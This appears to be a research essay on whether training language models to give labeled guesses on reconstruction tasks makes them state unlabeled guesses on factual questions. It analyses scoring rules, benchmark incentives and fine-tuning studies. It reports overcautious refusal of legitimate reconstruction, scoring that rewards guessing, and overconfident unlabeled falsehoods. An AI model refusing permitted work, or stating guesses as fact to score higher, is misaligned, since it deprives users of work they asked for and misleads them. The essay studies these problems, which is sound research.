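# Does rewarding labeled guesses lead language models to guess without labels on factual questions?

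## Labeled guesses, unlabeled guesses and what spillover would mean

A language model, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, writes by predicting which words are likely to come next. It can write fluently on almost any subject, including those on which it has little accurate information, and so it sometimes invents statements, known as hallucinations or fabrications. Developers put a lot of training into preventing this. But some useful tasks require invention, such as filling the gaps in a damaged text or expanding a summary back to full length. Developers can encourage a model to do these tasks by rewarding it for making an attempt and labeling the result as approximate. The worry is that a model trained this way will also start guessing when asked plain factual questions, without labeling the guesses. Nobody appears to have published an experiment that tests this directly. There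 are related experiments, but interpreting them requires a fairly exact definition of the bad outcome.

### Two requests

Suppose a user pastes in scraps of notes from a council meeting (Tuesday, bridge repair, cost doubled, vote put off, two residents angry) and asks the model to rebuild the paragraph they came from. Another user asks for the birth year of a little-known Victorian schoolteacher who published two papers on mosses.

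Rebuilding the paragraph is an *approximate task*, meaning a request whose best possible output is an estimate or a reconstruction. The original wording cannot be recovered from the notes. A good response is a readable paragraph, with a remark that the phrasing and order are guesses and that the notes gave no figure for the cost. The model can fail by declining on the grounds that it has never seen the original and would be making things up. It can also fail by inventing details, such as a repair cost of £2.4 million and a named councillor losing his temper, and presenting the result as the original.

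Asking for her birth year is a *closed factual question*, one with a single short correct answer that the model must give from memory, without documents or search. If the model does not know, it can say so and perhaps suggest the museum that keeps her specimens. Declining to answer for this reason is *abstention*. The model could also reply that she was probably born in the 1840s, since her papers came out in the 1870s, but that this is a guess. That is a *labeled guess*, an answer the model is unsure of and says is uncertain. The bad response is to state "1846" without qualification. That is an *unlabeled guess*, an answer the model is unsure of but states as if it were known, even if 1846 happens to be right.

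Here, a model "knows" a fact if it reliably produces the right answer from what it learned in pretraining, the long initial stage of training on a very large body of text.

### Reconstruction in practice, and why a model might refuse it

Requests like the council notes are a real use of these systems. In an early study with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, *Semantic Compression With Large Language Models*, Gilbert, Sandborn and colleagues had GPT-4 compress excerpts from short stories into as few characters as possible, then gave the result to GPT-4 in a separate chat with the instruction "Please decompress the following compressed text into its original form". Compression can be lossless, as in a PNG image, or lossy, as in a JPEG, which permanently discards some data. The study was about approximate recovery, but the instruction, which GPT-4 had drafted itself, asked for the original form and gave the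 model no cue to mark anything as uncertain.

Zou, Tong and Li (2026), in *Text-Preserving Lossy Text Compression*, studied the task more systematically, for uses such as an AI agent's stored memory, where capacity is limited and a roughly faithful copy of a long text is enough. They deleted between 10% and 90% of news articles by various rules and had a model restore the text from what remained. They instructed the model in the prompt not to add new facts. They also kept the output within 15% of the estimated original length, because models tended either to cut difficult passages short or to invent content.

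Even when most of the characters were deleted, the model still produced plausible news prose. The main measure of its reconstructions was BERTScore, which compares two texts by how close their words lie in a neural network's internal representation. Under the simplest rule, which keeps characters at regular intervals, the score was 0.989 with nine characters in ten kept, 0.827 with half kept and 0.823 with only one in ten kept. The last two scores are practically the same, although the reconstructions from one character in ten were close to pure invention. A reader who sees only the fluent prose can't tell the difference either, and would need a label to know how much to trust the details.

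The same study used *supervised fine-tuning*, further training in which a model learns to reproduce given target responses. Zou and colleagues trained a small open model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on about 2,000 pieces of news text to output the original when given a damaged version. The targets contained only the original text, so the model learned to produce reconstructions without labels. This does no harm in a compression pipeline, because whoever built it knows that the output is reconstructed. Training a general assistant this way would be questionable, and a developer who wants labels has to include them in the targets.

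The other main method is *reinforcement learning*, further training in which the model's own responses are scored and the higher-scoring ones become more likely. This could also be where the refusals come from. Suppose a scorer marks down any response that contains an unsupported detail. This pushes the model to abstain on the birth-year question, as intended, but it also penalizes every good response on the council notes, where the task is to supply such detail. A model that has learned the broad lesson never to produce anything it can't support will treat the reconstruction as a lie and decline. This is an inference from how the training works, not from a count of actual refusals, and it may matter less for some models than for others. A natural correction is to train the model on approximate tasks and reward it for both complying and labeling, so that it stops refusing and the user still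 learns what kind of text they have received.

### What two developers ask of their models

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) helps in judging whether the refusal is right by the developers' own standards. Published in January, it publicly sets out the values and conduct Anthropic wants from its Claude models. Its honesty standard rules out even white lies, but it applies only to sincere assertions, in which the model puts a claim forward as true. It exempts performative assertions, which both sides know are not a direct expression of the speaker's own view, such as brainstorming, counterarguments, persuasive essays and role play. It also allows a model to answer within a framework that is obvious from context, so the model can explain what a tarot card means without vouching for tarot.

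Reconstruction is not among those examples and only partly resembles them. A user who asks for the paragraph back knows that the model never saw it, which makes the output look performative. But the user may copy the £2.4 million into a report next week, and a persuasive essay carries less of that risk. The label removes most of this difference because it states the presumption that the context only suggests. The document gives little support for refusing in any case, since Anthropic tells Claude never to regard an unhelpful response as automatically safe.

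Two requirements apply to the birth year. Claude should sincerely assert only what it believes to be true, and it should convey neither more nor less confidence than it has. The second is a loose form of *calibration*, which technically means that stated confidence matches the share of answers that are correct at that confidence. If a model attaches "70% sure" to a hundred answers, about seventy of them should be right. A plain label such as "this is a guess" is less precise, but it can be tested in a similar way, by checking whether labeled answers are wrong noticeably more often than unlabeled ones. A model that labels every answer, or none, fails this test.

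The corresponding document for OpenAI's models, the *Model Spec* (2025), ranks responses in uncertain cases from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, abstention, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. On closed factual questions, then, labeling a wrong guess makes it less bad, but still worse than abstaining. In one example, a user asks for the MD5 hash of "gremlin". An MD5 hash is a 32-character string that a computer derives from a text and that nobody can estimate. OpenAI wants the model to say that it is unsure and recommend a tool. Answering "I believe it's" followed by a wrong hash is a violation, and giving the same hash without any qualification is a worse one.

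A different example in the document looks much more like an approximate task. The user wants a poem in which each line has exactly 9 or 13 syllables, which the model may well get wrong. OpenAI approves of a first attempt with advice to double-check the count, and faults the same attempt without that advice. The example does not include abstaining as an option. On a hard mathematics problem, replying that the question is too hard is a violation. Together, these cases roughly describe the behavior that training on labeled guesses is supposed to produce, which is to give a labeled attempt when the request calls for one and to abstain when a guess has almost no chance of being right.

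The ranking orders the responses without showing how much better one is than the next, so it does not settle how likely a guess must be to be correct before it is better than "I don't know". The suggested wording helps a little, with "I don't know" for when the model has no leading candidate and "I think" for when it has one that could easily be wrong. In training, someone has to turn such preferences into numbers, and a score that counts only correct answers already favors guessing.

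OpenAI also places the instruction to express uncertainty at its lowest level of authority, so context alone can override the requirement to label a guess. When a model's output goes straight into another program, OpenAI wants the model to return exactly what that program expects, without commentary. A model performing a reconstruction step in a software pipeline would therefore be right to omit the label. Training data that draws on real use could contain many such unlabeled attempts.

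All this comes from the October 2025 version. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list two later revisions, in December 2025 and August 2026, the second of which added a section on being clear about capabilities and limits. Both companies are describing how they want their models to behave. OpenAI measured how often its models follow the whole document and found 72% for GPT-4o and 87% for the much newer GPT-5.4 Thinking. Those figures cover every kind of instruction, so the rate for instructions about uncertainty could be higher or lower.

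Training on approximate tasks might cause trouble because, as Anthropic currently understands it, training Claude in even a narrow behavior often has broad effects on how the model understands itself. In Anthropic's example, a rule to always recommend professional help in emotional conversations might teach the model that it cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. Rewarding labeled guesses could similarly teach the model that it is open about its uncertainty, or that it comes up with an answer whatever the question.

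### Counting unlabeled falsehoods

*Spillover*, in what follows, means a rise in unlabeled guesses on closed factual questions that training on approximate tasks has caused. Most of the harm lies in the guesses that are wrong, and their number is a product of four factors:

$$F = N \times a \times (1 - l) \times e$$

$N$ is the number of questions whose answers the model does not know. The *attempt rate* $a$ is the share of those questions that it answers anyway, with or without a label. The *label rate* $l$ is the share of these attempts that are labeled as uncertain, and $e$ is the share of attempts that are wrong.

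Suppose a model gets 400 questions whose answers it doesn't know. If it attempts 30% of them, labels half of its attempts as guesses, and gets 90% of its attempts wrong, it produces 400 × 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 54 unlabeled falsehoods. If training on approximate tasks then doubles the attempt rate to 60%, the new count depends on what share of its attempts the model labels.

| | Before training | Attempts and labels both rise | Only attempts rise |
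|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt rate | 30% | 60% | 60% |
| Label rate | 50% | 75% | 50% |
| Abstentions | 280 | 160 | 160 |
| Right answers | 12 | 24 | 24 |
| Labeled falsehoods | 54 | 162 | 108 |
| Unlabeled falsehoods | 54 | 54 | 108 |

If the label rate rises to 75%, the model still states 54 falsehoods as fact, the same as before, but if the label rate stays at 50%, it states 108. A higher attempt rate is therefore not enough to show spillover without the label rate. A model that still attempts 30% of the questions but stops labeling altogether also states 108 falsehoods as fact, and measuring only attempts would miss this increase.

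The number of unlabeled answers stays constant only if their share of attempts falls in inverse proportion to the number of attempts. A model that began at 30% and 50% and ended up attempting every question would need to label 85% of its answers to keep the number of unlabeled ones at 54.

In the middle column, though, labeled falsehoods triple, from 54 to 162, while right answers rise by twelve. By OpenAI's ranking, most of the extra attempts are worse than the abstentions they replaced. Whether a user minds depends on what the guesses are for and on whether people still read a label after seeing it many times. The change makes the model worse for some purposes, but this is a different problem from stating invented facts confidently, and it has different remedies.

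The formula also simplifies by using a single error rate, $e$, for all attempts. A reasonably calibrated model would label its less certain answers and leave the better ones unlabeled, so $e$ should strictly be the error rate among unlabeled attempts. Training could then increase unlabeled errors without changing how often the model guesses or labels, if it made the model worse at choosing which answers to label.

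$N$ can change too, because fine-tuning can make a model forget facts. This is a third possible harm, alongside unlabeled guesses and too many labeled ones. If the model in the example forgot 200 facts, it would face 600 unknown questions and state 81 falsehoods without a label, while guessing and labeling at the same rates as before.

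## How the scoring rule decides between guessing, labeling and abstaining

A model that doesn't know a schoolteacher's birth year can state a year as fact, offer one as a guess, or decline to answer. Training on scores pushes the model toward whichever option earns the highest score on average, so the scoring rule affects both how often it attempts an answer and how often it labels an answer as a guess.

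*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) analyzes the choice between answering and abstaining. Three of its four authors worked at OpenAI. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) revised the argument for *Nature* and added an experiment, under the title *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. One part of their work shows, under simplifying assumptions, that a pretrained model's error rate on facts should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear only once in its training text. The rest concerns the tests that developers use to compare and select models after pretraining.

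### When only right answers count

Most of these tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for any other response, including "I don't know". If the model assigns a 10% probability to the schoolteacher having been born in 1846, its expected score is 0.1 points for answering "1846" and 0 for abstaining.

Under right-or-wrong grading, an answer with any chance above zero of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining, which always scores zero. Kalai and colleagues prove that abstaining is therefore never the best response, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers. There are finitely many possible answers and at least one is right, so at least one must have a chance above zero. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives the example of guessing a birthday. A blind guess is right one time in 365, so over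 thousands of questions a model that always guesses will score slightly higher than an equally knowledgeable one that abstains when unsure.

Labeling a guess earns no credit under this kind of grading. At best the grader ignores the label, and a strict grader might mark a hedged answer wrong.

Kalai and colleagues checked how common such grading is among ten benchmarks featured on popular leaderboards in mid-2025. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know", including GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), SWE-bench (repairs to real software) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from dozens of fields). The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to rate replies to real user requests on a ten-point scale. They judged from its instructions that "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 points for being unhelpful, while a fair reply containing invented facts could get 5 or 6. They did not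 test how the graders treat such replies.

### Charging for errors

The obvious remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers, as some school examinations do. Let a right answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. If the model's best answer has a chance $p$ of being right, answering beats abstaining when

$$p - L(1-p) > 0, \qquad \text{that is, when} \qquad p > t = \frac{L}{1+L}.$$

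The threshold $t$ is 50% with a penalty of 1, 75% with a penalty of 3, and 90% with a penalty of 9. (The 2025 preprint gives a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) A model that is 10% confident in the answer 1846 should abstain under all three penalties. With no penalty, the threshold is zero, so the model should always guess.

Giving credit for abstaining works as well as penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0.75 and a wrong answer 0, a model should again answer only if it is more than 75% confident. By answering, it risks 0.75 points to gain 0.25, the same three-to-one ratio as risking 3 points to gain 1.

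A tiny penalty for wrong answers removes the expected gain from blind guessing. For a birthday, a penalty of 1/364 of a point makes a random date break even. But a guess with a 10% chance of being right still gains points on average until the penalty reaches one ninth of a point. Most unlabeled guesses are probably closer to that than to a random draw, so a developer who wants to eliminate them needs a substantial penalty.

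The penalty for an error should depend on how much harm the error does. Kalai and colleagues note that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up load limit for an elevator. They cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 as an example of an existing "net score" that subtracts a point for each error. They consider its 50% confidence threshold arguably better than the usual zero, but wrong for many purposes.

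In *Measuring Language Model Hallucinations Through Distributional Correctness* (2025), Thomas Burns of Aleph Alpha raises the more basic objection that penalties ignore how a model spreads its uncertainty. One model might put 40% on 1846 and divide the rest among other years, while another puts 40% on 1846 and most of the rest on "I don't know". If both answer "1846", they get the same score, although the second was much closer to abstaining.

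### Adding labeled guesses

Kalai and colleagues score only right answers, wrong answers and abstentions. The following extension to labeled guesses is not in either of their papers, and its numbers are illustrative. A labeled right answer earns $1-k$, where $k$ is the penalty for hedging a right answer. A labeled wrong answer loses $M$, which is less than the penalty $L$ for an unlabeled wrong answer because the label warned the reader.

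| Response | Score if right | Score if wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain answer | 1 | −L |
| Labeled guess | 1 − k | −M |
| Abstention | 0 | 0 |

If $k$ is between 0 and 1 and $M$ is positive, these scores rank the five outcomes in the same order as OpenAI's Model Spec does.

A labeled guess earns $p(1-k) - M(1-p)$ on average. Comparing this with abstention, and then with a plain answer, gives two thresholds:

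$$\text{label rather than abstain when } p > \frac{M}{1-k+M},$$

$$\text{answer plainly rather than label when } p > \frac{L-M}{L-M+k}.$$

If $L = 3$, $M = 0.5$ and $k = 0.2$, the first threshold is 0.5/1.3, or about 38%, and the second is 2.5/2.7, or about 93%. A model that maximizes its score will abstain below 38% confidence, give a labeled guess between 38% and 93%, and answer without a label above 93%.

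| Chance of being right | Plain answer | Labeled guess | Abstention | Best response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | −2.60 | −0.37 | 0 | Abstain |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.15 | 0 | Label |
| 80% | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0 | Label |
| 95% | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0 | Answer plainly |

Without the option of labeling, the same model would answer plainly when its confidence is above 75% and abstain otherwise. With the option, it attempts more questions but gives fewer plain answers, because it now labels answers with confidence between 75% and 93%. If its confidence is accurate, fewer than one in twelve of its plain answers will be wrong. A well-chosen reward for labeled guesses could therefore both raise the attempt rate and reduce unlabeled falsehoods.

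Labeling is the best option over some range of confidence only if $M$ is smaller than $L(1-k)$, which means that the label must reduce the penalty by a larger proportion than it reduces the reward. In the example, $M$ has to stay below 2.4. The actual value of $M$ depends on the reader. Someone who copies the year into a family history and drops the "probably" barely benefits from the warning, so for that person $M$ is close to $L$.

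Kalai and colleagues note that a model that gave only wrong answers, each with 0% confidence, would be perfectly calibrated. They would often prefer that such a model withhold its answers, especially from users who disregard low-confidence warnings. In the extended scoring, a positive $M$ makes the model withhold its worst guesses.

### Scores that make labels disappear or lose their meaning

If errors carry no penalty ($L = M = 0$) and labeling lowers the score even slightly, unlabeled guessing always has the highest average score. At 10% confidence, with $k = 0.2$, a plain answer scores 0.10 on average, a labeled one 0.08 and abstention 0. The deduction for labeling doesn't have to be deliberate, since a grader who slightly prefers short or confident replies has the same effect. Penalizing labeled and unlabeled errors equally ($M = L$) doesn't encourage labeling either, because the label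 still incurs the deduction $k$ and brings nothing in return. The model then chooses between a plain answer and abstention.

The opposite mistake is to set $k = 0$ while letting labels soften the penalty. A labeled answer then has a higher expected score than a plain one whenever there is any chance of error, and the same score otherwise. The model should therefore label every answer it gives, even the capital of France, and readers could not use the labels to tell which answers are uncertain. Raising $k$ to 0.01 barely helps, because with the other numbers as before, plain answers score higher only above 99.6% confidence. Lowering that threshold to 90% would require a $k$ of about 0.28.

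If $M$ is zero as well, the model should never abstain. This resembles the reward for an approximate task. On the council notes, the developer rewards a labeled reconstruction, gives nothing for a refusal, and penalizes wrong details only lightly because nobody expects them to match the original. A model that applied this rule to the birth year would always give a year and always label it, so the result would be too many labeled guesses rather than spillover.

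Unlabeled guesses will increase only if the model guesses on factual questions without the label it uses on approximate tasks. This could happen if the model learns to attempt more answers without learning to label more of them. It could also happen if the same training run includes factual questions that earn points only for right answers, where even a slight preference for unhedged replies makes a plain guess the best response. That scoring would be enough to produce unlabeled guesses even without any approximate tasks. An experiment on spillover would have to keep the scoring of factual questions fixed, or researchers could attribute the guesses to the wrong part of the training.

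### Telling the model the rule

Examiners who deduct points for wrong answers usually announce it, and students adjust how much they guess. The American SAT used to do this, and several Indian entrance examinations still do. Tests for language models have mostly applied such penalties afterwards, without stating them in the question. Kalai and colleagues propose putting the rule in the question, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident, because a mistake loses 3 points and "I don't know" loses none. The *Nature* version of their paper calls this an *open rubric* question, one that states the scoring for right answers, errors and abstentions.

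They claim that stating the scoring rule ends the conflict between accuracy and caution. A reliable model can then guess when the rule rewards guessing and abstain when it doesn't, as people guess more in exams than in ordinary life. If the rule is unstated, a cautious model scores worse on accuracy and a bold one scores worse when errors are penalized, so only a model that is always right can be best under both kinds of scoring. If the rule is stated, one model can in principle be best at every threshold. It only has to act as though it had compared its confidence with the threshold, without having to express that confidence as a number.

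Their experiment used SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short, closed factual questions that OpenAI released in 2024. A typical question asks in which years Antonio López de Santa Anna was vice president. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei et al., 2024) describes the benchmark as intended to show whether models "know what they know". The grader marks each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. An ideal model answers as many questions correctly as possible and doesn't attempt those it isn't confident about. However, Kalai and colleagues note that people often quote only the share of correct answers.

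They tested four leading models of 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They also tried a simple way to reduce errors, in which the model answers the same question twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise. Each cell in the table shows the average score per question without this consistency check, followed by the score with it.

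| Model | No penalty, rule unstated | No penalty, rule stated | Penalty of 1, rule unstated | Penalty of 1, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

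The first column shows that, with no rule stated, the check lowered every model's accuracy, with Gemini 3 Pro falling from 0.71 to 0.61. But with a penalty of 1, the average score is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the table also shows how many errors the check prevented. Gemini's wrong answers fell by two thirds, from about 28% of the questions to about 9%, yet a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the check.

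When the question stated the rule, the check improved every score, and Gemini's accuracy rose from 0.71 to 0.73. With no penalty, however, the stated rule was never to abstain, so the researchers replaced the check with a prompt that picks the better of the two answers. The accuracy gain therefore comes from a different procedure, which makes the comparison a little uneven. Under a penalty of 1, the original check helped whether or not the question stated the rule.

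Stating the penalty had an effect even without the check. Under a penalty of 1, being told the rule raised Grok 4's score from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. With one exception, the models abstained more often as the stated threshold went up.

The four models abstained far too rarely. At penalties of 3 and 9, all of them scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by never answering. A model that answered only when its actual chance of being right exceeded the threshold would expect a score above zero. Kalai and colleagues attribute the result to strong overconfidence, but a model that estimates its chances fairly well and doesn't act on the instruction would get the same score.

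Some answers marked wrong may be correct. Inspect Evals' *SimpleQA/SimpleQA Verified*, the documentation for an open-source set of tests, lists incorrect reference answers among SimpleQA's faults, along with repeated questions and an uneven choice of topics. SimpleQA Verified, a smaller set of 1,000 questions, is meant to correct these faults. Large penalties magnify the effect of grading errors. At a penalty of 3, marking a model's correct answer wrong lowers its score on that question by four points. Gemini scores about −0.13 on the plain questions under that penalty, and such errors on 4% of the questions would be enough to explain why its score is below zero. The other three models score between about −0.5 and −0.9, too far below zero for a few incorrect reference answers to matter much.

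### What happens when nobody states a threshold

When Kalai and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5-mini the plain SimpleQA questions, it left 63.2% unanswered, got 16.0% right and got 20.8% wrong. The older o4-mini left only 2.6% unanswered, got 20.6% right and got 76.8% wrong. Scoring by accuracy alone ranks o4-mini higher, even though it made almost four times as many errors.

When both models were told in the question that only right answers counted and that they should make their best guess, GPT-5-mini left 1.5% of questions unanswered. Its accuracy rose to 21.8%, ahead of o4-mini's 20.2%, but its error rate rose to 76.7%. It stopped abstaining on roughly 62% of the questions, which added about 6 percentage points to its accuracy and 56 to its error rate. About nine in ten of the extra guesses were wrong, so GPT-5-mini had been right to abstain.

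This result is fairly encouraging about spillover, because GPT-5-mini could guess on nearly every question when asked to but still abstained on most when it wasn't. A request to rebuild a paragraph from notes also implies that a guess is welcome, though less explicitly than a scoring rule does. A model that distinguishes between situations where a guess is invited and those where it isn't could learn to guess in the first without changing its behavior in the second. But the experiment changed only the instructions, so it doesn't show whether the model would still abstain by default after long training that rewarded attempts.

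The default matters because users rarely state a confidence threshold, as Kalai and colleagues concede. Someone who asks for a birth year doesn't say how much a wrong answer would matter, so the model falls back on what it learned in training. Kalai and colleagues also concede that sorting responses into right, wrong and abstained leaves out phrases such as "I would guess". They mention hedging, omitting details and asking a question as other ways to signal uncertainty, and warn that stating exact probabilities can sound unnatural. SimpleQA has no separate grade for labeled guesses. Some of GPT-5-mini's extra answers may have been labeled, but the published results show only how often it attempted an answer.

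### Scores as a pressure on developers

Kalai and colleagues did not train any models for these experiments. They show mathematically that accuracy scores reward guessing, and experimentally that such scores make one method of reducing errors look bad. They also claim that these scores make released models guess more, because developers use them throughout development to choose data, designs and training methods. This is plausible, but they do not measure the size of the effect. OpenAI is also cautious, writing that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations" but that most of them encourage guessing.

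OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it abstained far more than o4-mini and scored lower on plain SimpleQA accuracy. This is evidence that whatever made the model more cautious outweighed the incentive to guess, at least on questions like these.

In reinforcement learning the connection is more direct, because the score changes the model itself instead of influencing a developer's choice between models. Experiments that reward attempts, or accurate statements of confidence, are better evidence of what training does. Even then, a score directly rewards behavior only on the tasks it covers. Rewarding labeled reconstructions of council notes doesn't change the reward for inventing a birth year. If the model starts inventing birth years anyway, it must be because of how it generalizes from one kind of request to another, which can't be predicted by calculating rewards.

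The kind of spillover that could be seen also depends on how often a model abstains before training. On the plain questions, Gemini 3 Pro left only about 1% unanswered and Claude Opus 4.5 about a third. Training on approximate tasks could hardly raise Gemini's attempt rate on SimpleQA, so any spillover there would have to be a drop in labeling. Opus 4.5 and GPT-5-mini abstained often enough that a rise in guessing would be easy to see.

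## What training on unfamiliar facts does to factual answers

Fine-tuning can change a model's answers to questions that the training never covered. The best-known evidence comes from Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* After they taught a model facts it had not learned in pretraining, it began to give wrong answers to other questions it could previously answer.

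One explanation is that the model practiced answering without knowledge and then did the same on other questions, but later experiments point mainly to a different cause. If practice does have this effect, approximate tasks look dangerous because they give a model plenty of it. None of this work measured whether a model becomes more willing to guess when it doesn't know.

### Teaching a model facts it doesn't know

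Gekhman and colleagues used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had been pretrained but not trained to follow instructions. They took their questions from EntityQuestions, a collection of short questions, built from Wikidata entries, about facts such as where a place is located or who founded a company.

The researchers first determined which answers the model already knew. For each question, they wrote ten prompts, each with four solved examples of the same type. They recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled answers under each prompt, for a total of 170 answers per question. They then sorted the questions into four categories.

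| Category | Result of the test | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | Most likely answer right under all ten prompts | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | Most likely answer right under some prompts | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | Most likely answer never right, but some sampled answer right | 17% |
| Unknown | None of the 170 answers right | 36% |

An *unfamiliar example* is a training example from the Unknown category, one whose answer the model did not already know from pretraining. The sorting seems to have worked well, because even after fine-tuning, no version of the model got more than 3.2% of the Unknown test questions right.

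The researchers fine-tuned the model on sets of 6,142 questions and answers, varying the share of unfamiliar examples and keeping the mix of question types the same. Every training answer was correct, so the model could not have learned its later errors from false answers. They tested it on questions about other people, places and things. In one condition, they stopped training when accuracy on a separate set of questions peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data. In the other, they trained for 50 passes, by which time the model reproduced every training answer.

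The model learned unfamiliar examples much more slowly than known ones. At the early stopping point, it had learned most of the known examples and only a few of the unfamiliar ones, and removing the unfamiliar ones made almost no difference to test accuracy. After 50 passes, the unfamiliar examples clearly lowered test accuracy, and the drop grew with their share of the training set. The next table shows test accuracy for models trained on a single category.

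| Trained only on | Stopped early | After 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| MaybeKnown | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| WeaklyKnown | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Unknown | 37.5% | 25.8% |

Most of the fall in the last row came from questions the model had answered most reliably before this training. Its accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions dropped from 95.6% to 55.8%, a net loss of about 980 correct answers on 2,464 questions.

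Gekhman and colleagues summarized the pattern with a linear regression, using measurements taken after every pass and for every mixture of known and unfamiliar examples:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ is the number of known examples the model has learned so far, divided by the training set size, and $u$ is the same fraction for unfamiliar examples. Suppose half the training set is unfamiliar. When the model has learned 90% of the known half and 10% of the unfamiliar half, $k$ is 0.45, $u$ is 0.05 and the predicted accuracy is 39.8%. Once it has learned every example, both are 0.5 and the predicted accuracy is 36.4%, a loss of 3.4 points. For such a training set, the researchers measured a fall from 43.0% to 38.8%, a loss of 4.2 points. The formula gets the size of the loss about right, but the accuracies it predicts are two or three points too low.

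Performance also fell on question types missing from the training set. The coefficients were +3.2 and −3.0 on seven such types, and the largest loss was about 6 points, compared with 14 on the types in training. Learning the locations of unfamiliar places could thus make the model worse at saying who founded a company. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning to produce answers that its existing knowledge doesn't support.

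### Habit, capacity or interference

That interpretation goes back to a conjecture by John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, in a 2023 talk at Berkeley. Fine-tuning rewards the model for producing the target answer whether or not it has already learned the fact. A model that hasn't learned when the schoolteacher was born is still trained to answer "1846", and this may teach it to answer questions even when it hasn't learned the facts. That habit would not be specific to schoolteachers or birth years.

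At least two other explanations are possible. The model might have limited capacity, so that new facts push out old ones. Or new facts might interfere with old ones that the model represents in a similar way.

Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, tried to distinguish between these explanations. They first reproduced the original effect in three open models (Qwen 2.5 with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters, and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion). They trained the smallest model, which they used for most of the work, on 8,000 HighlyKnown and 8,000 Unknown facts. Its accuracy on other HighlyKnown facts peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they trained it on the HighlyKnown facts alone, accuracy stayed near 96%.

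Unfamiliar facts may not be the only cause of such losses. In *Gradual Learning*, Li, Fu and colleagues (2024) trained two models only on MaybeKnown facts. About half of those facts became HighlyKnown, but Qwen2-7B's most likely answer was never right after training on 9% of the facts that had been HighlyKnown before, compared with 1% for LLaMA3-8B. Some of this movement between categories is chance, because the sorting relies on random prompts, but after retesting a model without this training, Li and colleagues attributed much of it to the training.

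To find the cause, Kaplan and colleagues invented places and taught the model which country each was in. Some had city-like names made from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena. Others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The question wording and training procedure were the same for both kinds of name, and the model learned all the new facts.

Training on a million invented places with city-like names lowered the model's accuracy on real locations it had known by 39 percentage points. Training on places named with random identifiers lowered it by at most 4 points, whether there were a thousand places or a million. In another test with 10,000 places, the researchers replaced one or two pieces of each city-like name with fragments of random identifiers. Before training, they also measured how similar the model's internal representations of the invented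 names were to those of real cities.

| Names of the invented places | Similarity to real cities | Accuracy lost, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 |
| City-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 |
| City-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 |
| City-like | 0.71 | 10.3 |

The more a new name resembled a real city's name, the more the model forgot. Replacing real countries in the answers with invented ones or random labels hardly changed how much it forgot.

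This difference is hard to explain by a lack of capacity, because the model also has to store a million facts about random identifiers. It also counts against the habit explanation, because both sets of names gave the model equal practice at answering questions it hadn't known. A general habit should therefore have done similar damage in both cases. Kaplan and colleagues call the difference "difficult to reconcile with a purely behavioral account".

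A measurement inside the model supports interference. During the first pass through the data, the model's representations of known cities shifted by about 5% whichever names it was learning. With random identifiers the shift stopped there, but with city-like names it continued to about 11%. So the representations of known cities moved further when the new names resembled them, which wouldn't be expected if training had changed only the model's willingness to answer.

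### A simple model of interference

Kaplan and colleagues explain why similarity should matter by treating the language model as an associative memory. Each subject, such as Milan, has an internal representation, which is a list of numbers $k$. The stored facts turn this list into a score for every possible answer, and the highest-scoring answer wins. A training step on a new fact about subject $j$ changes the score of answer $y$ for an old subject $h$ by roughly

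$$\Delta s_y(h) = \eta \, c \, \langle k_j, k_h \rangle .$$

The learning rate $\eta$ sets the size of each training step. The factor $c$ depends on the answers involved and on what the model currently predicts for the new subject. The last term measures how much the two representations overlap, and it is the only part that depends on the old subject. Training the model to answer that Bergadena is in Greece therefore also raises the score of Greece for Milan, in proportion to the overlap. If enough new facts have this effect, the score of Greece exceeds that of Italy, and the model no longer gives the correct country for Milan.

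When a model learns many new facts, the risk of forgetting an old one grows with $S$, the number of new facts multiplied by their average squared overlap with the old fact. Forgetting should therefore increase with both the number of new facts and their similarity to old ones, as it did for city-like names.

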